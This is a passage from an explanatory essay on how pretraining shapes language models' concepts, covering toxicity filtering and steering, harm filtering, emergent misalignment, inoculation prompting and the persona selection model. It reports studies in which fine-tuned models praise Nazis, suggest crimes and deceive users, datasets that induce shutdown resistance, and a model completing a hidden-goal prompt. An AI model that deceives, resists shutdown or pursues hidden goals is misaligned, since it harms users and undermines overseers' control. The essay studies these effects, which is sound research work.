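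A test with internet slang comes closer to testing new concepts, since many of the example posts dated from 2022 and 2023. Given four example posts, CoLLEGe picked the right definition from four options 60.0% of the time, compared with 53.8% for putting the posts in the prompt. One of the slang terms was "beige flag", which means a harmless but annoying habit. That combination may have been new to Llama 2, but its pretraining had already covered the concepts of harmlessness, annoyance and habit.

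In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used many more examples and no additional network. They added a new word to Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's embedding, on 2,100 examples per concept. Each example consisted of a question, the instruction "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and an answer that illustrated the concept. The seven concepts included flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers.

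Each word's score measures how far it moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. Across all seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead worked far less well with Gemma, but quite well with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

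Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the new words meant. Gemma could often define them, though the training had included no definitions. The researchers tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word, and on average the definitions closed 83% of the gap. So for most of these concepts, Gemma's existing vocabulary could do nearly everything the new word did. One of the synonyms Gemma offered for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened Gemini's answers. Both models apparently already associated "lack" with brevity, which English speakers don't.

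Both methods mostly add names. CoLLEGe gives a new name to a concept the model already has, or to a combination of several. Neologism learning does the same for styles of answering, including some that no single English word covers. Its best candidate for adding more than a name is a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability, a concept that few-shot examples generally failed to convey. Even so, the frozen network alone turns that word into an answer, so the word can only make use of features that the network already computes.

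But an embedding holds a fair amount of information. Gemma's has 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 41,000 bits, which is several times the length of the short program that raised Olmo3's maths score. That is enough room for quite elaborate combinations of existing concepts, and how elaborate a combination must be to count as a new concept is a matter of definition.

Neither method has been tested on a concept that its model is known to lack, and talkie could be used for that test. Researchers could add a word for "Python program" to talkie and to its twin, then train only that word's embedding in each model, using the same examples. If talkie remained far behind however many examples they used, one new word would not be enough to make up for the missing text. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples nearly closed the gap on software problems, but it changed the model's weights.

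## Toxic training text and the concept of harm

talkie lacks some concepts because nobody had written about them before 1931. Developers also leave text out of pretraining on purpose. Many filter out toxic web pages, meaning those with insults, slurs, threats or obscenity, so that the model won't imitate them. But a developer who later uses examples to teach the model what counts as toxic needs it to recognise what those examples have in common. The model may have learned to do that from the very pages the filter removes.

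### What a filter takes away

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects of filtering. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion weights on versions of C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages. For some versions, they removed pages that an automatic rater, Jigsaw's Perspective API, scored above some level of toxicity. For another, they removed the least toxic pages. They measured how often each model wrote toxic text and how well it identified toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

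| Pages removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Toxic, moderate filter | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Toxic, strictest filter | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

The loss in identification was small on most tests, but on a set of hate speech written to fool classifiers, the strictest toxicity filter lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 75.6%. Having less training text doesn't explain this, because a filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4 and slightly improved identification. Fine-tuning all the models on the same labelled examples didn't make up for what the toxicity filter had removed.

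### Twelve directions in four dimensions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a geometric explanation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Networks often represent a feature such as toxicity as a direction in the space of their representations, with more toxic text further along it. A space with M dimensions has at most M directions at right angles to each other. If a network has more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and changing one feature also changes those it overlaps with. Li and colleagues suspected that rare features overlap the most.

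Their measure of overlap is called entanglement:

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Here v_i is a vector of length 1 in the direction of feature i, and v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between v_i and v_j. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as at least one of them. The formula ignores the cosine's sign because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as identical ones.

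If N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M, the most entangled feature must have an entanglement of at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For three features in two dimensions, this gives √(1/4), or 0.5. Three lines spaced 60 degrees apart achieve it. One feature can have less overlap only if others have more. If the three directions point at 10, −10 and 90 degrees, the third has an entanglement of 0.17, but the first two have 0.94.

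Li and colleagues tested their idea on a toy transformer whose representations have only four dimensions. Its training data came from three sources, each of which cycles through the same four symbols in its own order. This gives 12 distinct sequences, each counted as a feature. The bound for 12 features in four dimensions is √(8/44), or 0.43, though the best possible arrangement has a largest overlap of 0.5. When one source supplied very little of the data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features, which was about 0.8 and still far higher than the geometry required.

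### Adding 4chan to the training text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They trained every version on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, but varied the number of added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, so that these made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the total. They trained each version twice.

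They then trained a probe on every attention head in the version without 4chan and the one with 25%, to separate toxic from harmless statements, many of them about minority groups. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the version with 4chan (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference was clearer among the best heads, as the version with 4chan had more heads with highly accurate probes. So the model had already learned from clean text most of what the probes could detect. This is plausible because C4 includes news and legal documents, which describe plenty of abuse without being abusive.

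Li and colleagues next tried to make the models less toxic by steering them. As the model generated text, they pushed the activity of the 30 heads with the best probes away from the toxic direction. The next table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. It also gives the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
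|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. When both were weakly steered, it was much less toxic. On ToxiGen, the weakly steered 4chan model was also less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and its loss was far lower. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the weakly steered 4chan model was about as toxic as the clean model with medium steering and its loss was only 0.07 lower.

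Steered toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. It increased at higher shares but stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues don't expect 10% to be the right share for other models.

The losses fit the geometric explanation less well. Medium and strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss about twice as much as the clean model's. If training on 4chan had simply moved the toxic direction away from everything else, steering of a given strength should have done less damage to the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement in Olmo, since nobody knows how many features a real model has, so it remains a guess that what happened in the toy transformer also happens in the language model.

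They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. It lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by 2.5 points, to 38.9, and the 4chan model's by 22 points, to 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gave the two models similar scores, 39.3 and 37.6. Strong steering also reduced the success rate of automated attack prompts to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200 that could well be due to chance.

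These results come from one small model with little training by current standards, and most of them concern steering. "Toxic" here means text that the Perspective API scores as toxic, which is mainly abusive language rather than, for example, calm instructions for committing fraud. Li and colleagues also didn't compare 4chan with an equal amount of polite forum posts, so some of the benefit may come from training on informal conversation.

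Other researchers have made models less toxic by removing toxic training text, rewriting it or reducing its influence. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic text before training, which substantially lowered toxicity but slightly reduced the quality of the model's writing. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) identifies the words in the training data that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence. It reports up to three times less toxicity than DPO and similar methods. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), dropping the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic from a small training set reduced the model's social bias more than dropping the same number of harmless sentences. Reducing a model's exposure to toxic text can evidently make its output less toxic. Li and colleagues' results matter more for a developer who plans to correct the model after pretraining.

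### Preference training and the features it finds

If DPO works better on a model that has learned more about toxicity, it probably uses what the model learned. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines an older model, GPT-2 medium, before and after DPO. Its layers contain thousands of units, each of which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's representation when active. Some of these lists make swear words and insults more likely.

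DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the lists were virtually unchanged. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the representation so that the toxic units became active less often. When Lee and colleagues made seven of those units ten times as sensitive, the score went back up to 0.458. Preference training had taught the model to avoid activating its toxic features but had not removed them.

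Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. In GPT-2 and three newer models, reduced activity in the toxic units explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from slight changes in activity across many units, about half of which pushed the representation away from toxicity while the others pushed it closer. This correction doesn't change the role of pretraining. In all four pretrained models, Yang and colleagues found a direction that identified toxicity with over 91% accuracy. They reduced toxicity more than DPO did by shifting the activity of units according to how they aligned with that direction, without changing any weights.

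Training seems to have selected a concept that GPT-2 already had. But Lee and colleagues generated the toxic half of each training pair by steering GPT-2 towards its own toxic direction, so the examples illustrated a distinction the model was already known to make. They couldn't have shown what happens when the developer's concept differs from the model's.

The evidence on refusal is more mixed. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and researchers can extract a refusal direction from them. But according to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), post-training changes this direction, and the base model's version has only a limited effect in the post-trained model. Post-training seems to alter something the model already has, as Laubrock also found for true and false statements.

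### Reading about harm

Toxic language is only a small part of harm. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a broader notion that includes fraud, hacking, violence and disinformation. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then gave every model the same post-training, which included practice at refusing harmful requests. Next, they fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which tends to make models refuse less often. Finally, they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

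| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues think it was not trained on enough harmful material to learn how to respond to it. In another test, a language model rewrote each moderately harmful page to cover the same subject and explain what was wrong. For example, a page selling a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching happened. The model trained on these rewritten pages resisted harmful requests better than the one trained on the originals.

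So a model may need to learn about harm but not need to read harmful text. The last two rows are weaker evidence on this point, because refusals and moral lessons demonstrate the behaviour that the test measures. A model can improve on the test by imitating them, even if its concept of harm does not improve.

Maini and colleagues also tried leaving harmful pages in the training data and scattering a warning marker through them. During generation, a search procedure looks one step ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations that the marker is most likely to follow. Together with the other measures, this reduced the success rate to 8.4%, compared with about 30% when the marker was first introduced in post-training. A few labelled examples late in training linked the marker to harm much less firmly than pretraining did.

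In the follow-up *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on only safe text at first and varied when they added the rewritten text, refusals and markers. Base models trained only on safe text throughout were again the least safe. The earlier the other material appeared, the better a probe could separate safe from harmful text. In ordinary use, however, the safest base models were those that first received this material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Adding it early was best only with the search procedure that checks for the marker. A clearer representation of harm helps most when some part of the system uses it. Similarly, Olmo's extra knowledge of toxicity made it more toxic until someone steered it.

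### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better against technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release a model's weights publicly without releasing knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they removed the 8 or 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on subjects such as dangerous viruses.

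The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. On questions about the removed subjects, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models resisted learning it for 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

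Despite the filter, the models answered well when given the summary of a paper that contained the answer. They evidently had enough general biology to understand the summary and lacked only the particular facts.

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success seemed to conflict with the results of Li and Maini. They tested models from Maini's project and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that the explanation lies in the difference between knowledge and propensities, which are tendencies to behave in some way. A filter can remove facts about a virus because they are precise and appear in only a small share of documents. Being toxic, or going along with a harmful request, is a propensity and takes no precise knowledge. They accept that a model may need to understand bad behaviour of this kind to resist it.

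They offer this as speculation, but it fits the idea of counting the bits a learner still needs. An insult consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order, so a model that has never read one has little left to learn before it can write one. In GPT-2, changing seven units was enough to bring toxicity back. Restoring the facts in thousands of virology papers takes far more information.

Applying the concept of harm depends partly on knowledge, because a model that knows nothing about viruses may not recognize which of two questions about them is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues didn't turn their models into assistants, so their results don't show whether the models trained on filtered data could learn to refuse such questions.

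Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested something close to this, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation. Based on earlier work on toxicity, they expected a filtered model to have trouble learning to refuse medical questions, but it learned to refuse them better than the unfiltered model did.

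A model can therefore avoid a subject it knows very little about. The gaps in its knowledge may even help, by making medical questions look different from all others. But while a rough idea of medicine is enough to recognise a medical question, the subject of a request doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about the same drug, and a model that refuses both has learned which topic to avoid without learning what makes the poisoner's request harmful.

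## Value examples that teach a broader concept than intended

Examples of conduct can also teach a model far more than the people who chose them intended. Any set of examples fits several concepts, and if pretraining has made one of them especially easy to learn, the model may learn that one even if the developer meant another. In the best-studied case, the examples were faulty computer code.

### Insecure code

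In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards, on subjects unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, using "misaligned" to mean harmful, deceptive or malicious.

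Some of the same researchers returned to the experiment a year later. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to general questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned. The share was 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

The original study had two controls, and neither made the model broadly misaligned. In one, the model trained on secure code written for the same requests. In the other, it trained on the same insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. The second control is more informative because only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggested that someone who slips insecure code into a stranger's program probably has bad intentions, while someone who supplies it for a class may not.

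The class request prevented less misalignment than it first appeared to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated that control with GPT-4.1, and the model again gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. But when they put the questions inside text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same text added. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

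Bad examples from other fields have the same result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became misaligned, so the effect can't simply be a loss of that training.

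### Why thousands of examples don't settle the meaning

According to the size principle, 6,000 examples that all concern code should overwhelmingly favour a narrow concept. If coding made up a tenth of the situations in which an assistant could do harm, and the examples were drawn at random from the concept, each example would multiply the odds of "writes insecure code" over "is malicious" by ten.

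But the examples don't work as random draws here, because fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict the answers and takes the requests as given, as in the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The model never has to account for the fact that every request was about code. Suppose a malicious assistant and one that merely writes bad code would both give an insecure answer to a coding request 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio between the two concepts is 1 after the first example and still 1 after 6,000, so the posterior is the same as the prior. A network doesn't calculate posteriors, but both concepts fit its training data too, so its inductive bias determines which one it learns.

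A developer could add ordinary, helpful answers to other requests, which would serve as negative examples of malice. That rules out one concept and leaves two:

| What the model might learn | Fits the insecure code | Fits the ordinary answers | Plain question | Question in a code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code | yes | yes | normal answer | normal answer |
| Be malicious | yes | no | malicious | malicious |
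| Be malicious when the text looks like code | yes | yes | normal answer | malicious |

Dubiński and colleagues found behaviour like that in the last row. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary answers. It gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) told it to put its answer in a Python template. In another test, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

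The recipes contained no advice about boredom, so the model had learned something broad about conduct and attached it to a fairly narrow cue. Including good answers to general questions in a code template would presumably have ruled this out in the first experiment. But the developer would need to know which cue to include, and can't tell from the examples which one the model has picked up.

### The narrow lesson and the broad one

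Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the broad and narrow solutions on efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it fits the training data well with only a small change to the model, and stable if it still fits after small disturbances to that change. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the broad solution was much easier to reach. The narrow solution exists and corresponds to a different direction in the model's representations, but ordinary fine-tuning arrives at the broad one by default.

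Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to reach a less harmful solution without adding data. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed during a run. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial advice at least as well as the other but behaved clearly better on other subjects. These differences shrank as they used more questions in the comparison. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because all the runs may have been heading for the same solution.

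They also found signs that the earlier training influences how harmful a model becomes. Using a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning, they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful its later answers would be. This worked for both the pretrained and the post-trained model. However, fine-tuning on real chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site caused some broad misalignment even when users had voted those answers highest, though the lowest-voted answers caused more. Some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may therefore be ordinary damage from further training.

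Wang and colleagues looked for the broad concept inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, and they trained it on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pretraining text because they expected the concepts that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They then checked which features became more active after they trained GPT-4o on bad answers.

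The researchers named the feature with the strongest influence on misalignment "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it responds most to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice.

Emergent misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model received only a score for each wrong answer, which carries far less information than a written example. They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. If so, broad misalignment is one of the concepts that pretraining supplies, and training on bad car advice selects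 it.

The change was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code brought GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers down to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But such quick recoveries can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar recovery that depended largely on the length of the answers. When lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned again. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after 10,000 ordinary chat examples, a model that seemed fine on plain questions still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code template.

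### Bird names and favourite composers

Harmless examples can have equally broad effects. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. The models then responded as though it were the 19th century, and one gave the number of US states as 38.

Another of their datasets contained 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer. These questions all required the same unusual answer format, which the dataset's other 3,000 ordinary examples did not use. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well when it answered in the normal format. Dubiński and colleagues found that when it used the unusual format, 31% of its answers to "What is your name?" contained "Hitler" and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

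Millions of people like Wagner, so one such answer barely narrows down who is being described, but many answers together can identify one person. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20), so 20 answers would be enough if each one ruled out half the remaining candidates. The examples contained no instruction to be cruel or to praise dictators, so the model must have got that behavior from what it had already learned about the man.

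Such effects may be fairly common among possible datasets. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for ordinary-looking training sets, usually of about 150 examples, that would produce one of eight unrelated behaviours. These included recommending self-harm, resisting shutdown and talking like someone from the 19th century. They found 6,575 such datasets. Although the search used a model with only 1.7 billion weights, 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried.

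People found these effects hard to foresee. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and, for each one, chose a behaviour they thought it would produce from a list of the eight. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets produced several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, although much of its lead came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets produced.

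Ye and colleagues searched for these datasets on purpose, so the total doesn't show how often a developer would produce one by accident. Many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when the researchers retrained the model. However, they report an accidental case, in which Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a set of training examples about business skills had made the model less honest.

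The spread of a trait may be more regular than these cases suggest. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly a trait appears in the subject a model trained on with how strongly it appears in another subject. For any pair of subjects, the two strengths fall along nearly the same line across model families and sizes. A developer might therefore be able to measure this relation on a small model first, if they know which trait to look for.

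### Naming the unwanted trait

The class request suggests a remedy, which is to change what the examples imply. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding to the training prompts a sentence that names the unwanted trait, then leaving it out when people use the model.

The simplest test used answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added to every training prompt, GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the sentence was removed. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

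Surprise may explain this. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 in 1,000. Such an answer carries about 10 bits of surprise, and training changes the weights to reduce it. If the added sentence raises the probability to 90%, only about 0.15 bits are left. The capitals are as surprising as before, so they account for most of what the model still has to learn.

The same method worked for emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples, and the model still learned to write insecure code but became far less misaligned elsewhere. A more specific prompt, which told the model that its code often had a subtle error, also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the error did not. Training on a dataset about unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused some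 broad misalignment, and the malicious prompt reduced that too.

This resembles saying "this colour" while pointing at something brown. In both cases, a few words change what the same example teaches, but only if the learner already understands those words. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the sentence about Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than the sentence about capitals. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a related finding that sentences protect better when they already bring out the unwanted trait more strongly.

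The comparison fails in two ways. "This colour" directs the learner to the feature being taught, whereas an inoculation sentence marks something in the examples that the model should not learn, much like telling a child that an actor is only pretending to be cruel. More seriously, a person who has learned "sepia" can use the word without anyone mentioning colour again, but an inoculated model may learn to associate the trait with the inoculation sentence.

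Dubiński and colleagues added an inoculation sentence, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to the training prompts of the Hitler dataset. In nine of ten runs, this largely or completely stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when there was no system prompt. When they put the sentence back, the model called itself Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Some models also did this after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. Results varied widely between runs, and a different inoculation sentence produced a much narrower trigger.

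How far a lesson spreads seems to depend on the character that the training prompt evokes. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours and 15 system prompts. One behaviour was mentioning goblins, after a case at OpenAI in which training under a "nerdy" persona led a chatbot to bring up goblins in unrelated conversations. For each model they calculated

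narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

They also measured, before training, how far each prompt moved the model's representations from their usual state. Prompts that moved them further produced narrower lessons, with a correlation of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. They then trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it normally would without one, before teaching it flattery under that prompt. The flattery spread much more, and the narrowness fell from 26 points to under 6. This suggests that a sentence about evil keeps the lesson narrow because it evokes a character far from the model's usual one.

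Inoculation can still be worth using. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning, and began using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments suggest two possible reasons for the reduction. The trigger was weaker when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, with 11.6% of its answers misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's. The trigger was also weaker when the training data included written reasoning, which may explain why the bad answer was acceptable.

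### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer a single account of many of these results. They argue that predicting text requires a model of the people in it. To continue a story about two colleagues competing for a job, a language model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining therefore produces a large repertoire of characters, or personas. Post-training elicits and refines one of these, called the Assistant. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, but applied to character instead of knowledge and ability.

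On this account, we can predict the effect of a training example by working out what sort of character would give this answer to this request, and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character. Someone who puts flaws into code without saying so is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes flawed code for a security class is being helpful. Someone who uses old bird names may well be living at a time when the United States had only 38 states. In each case, the examples are evidence about who is speaking, and the model infers the character's other traits from what it learned in pretraining.

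The toxic persona feature is some of the best evidence for this, since it responds both to dubious characters in documents and to an assistant that has become misaligned. Marks and colleagues also describe research that found a direction in models' representations with helpful, professional characters, including the Assistant, at one end. This direction exists before post-training. In an odder example of their own, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the standard example in stories about AI takeover.

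### Gradual effects and missing characters

The sharpest objection comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close 822 prompts lay to the bad training examples in the original model's representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they instead told models to act evil, the average correlation was close to zero. If fine-tuning had simply switched the Assistant to an evil character, the two correlations should have been more similar.

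Li and colleagues also found that the format of the examples matters. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. Different datasets did not always lead to the same internal change. In one model, removing the direction associated with insecure code from a version trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

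These results are evidence against a single evil persona that any bad example can activate. They are less damaging to the broader idea that training draws on characters from pretraining, because a model could adopt different characters, or adopt one to different degrees in different contexts. But if the account allows any mixture of characters in any context, it is hard to test. For instance, it is not obvious why someone who likes out-of-tune recorders should also be malicious. The correlation also overstates how predictable any one answer is, since Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer where it was strongest.

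Marks and colleagues have a similar difficulty explaining behaviour that no person would show, such as a model stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They attribute it to the model simulating the Assistant imperfectly, as a novelist may have a character state the wrong boiling point for water. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but if every unusual behaviour can be explained as a flaw in the simulation, very little could count against the theory.

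They leave open whether understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the underlying network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is more like an operating system and has no goals except those of the characters it runs. In between, the network might learn a simple rule for switching characters, and that rule could serve a goal that none of the characters has. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, which would deceive the user even though no character is being dishonest.

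One experiment suggests that post-training also affects what a model writes for characters other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide between two tasks, a dice problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained version showed no such preference. The Assistant's preferences may have carried over to other characters, or the network itself may have acquired them, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

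Long reinforcement learning is a more fundamental challenge. Networks that started from random weights, with no human games to imitate and no characters to select, have learned through reinforcement learning to play chess and Go better than any person. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training on a large enough scale could likewise build goals and abilities that owe little to any persona. They cite mixed evidence on whether current post-training does anything similar. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, but small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

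Marks and colleagues expect a persona to remain the easiest solution as long as the task is to converse as a helpful, knowledgeable person would. It may stop being the easiest when the task is to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings, which no character in the training text has done. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but their impression, which was not based on measurement, was that the persona account did not become a worse guide to how assistants behave.

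## Adding documents about well-behaved AI before value training

If post-training mostly selects a character that pretraining supplied, as the persona selection model holds, developers could try to supply better characters before post-training begins. Ordinary training text includes a lot of science fiction and AI safety research about AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. A model trained on this text may learn to predict that an AI assistant will act the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models from scratch on different kinds of text about AI.

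### Fifteen million documents about AI

Each model has 6.9 billion weights. It trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion more in midtraining, a last stage of pretraining that uses better-quality text. There were four main versions:

- **Natural:** the web text as it was, including whatever people had written about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text with most documents about AI removed. The filter dropped anything that mentioned "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", for example, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It caught about 9% of the pretraining text.
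- **Misaligned:** natural text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which an AI behaves badly.
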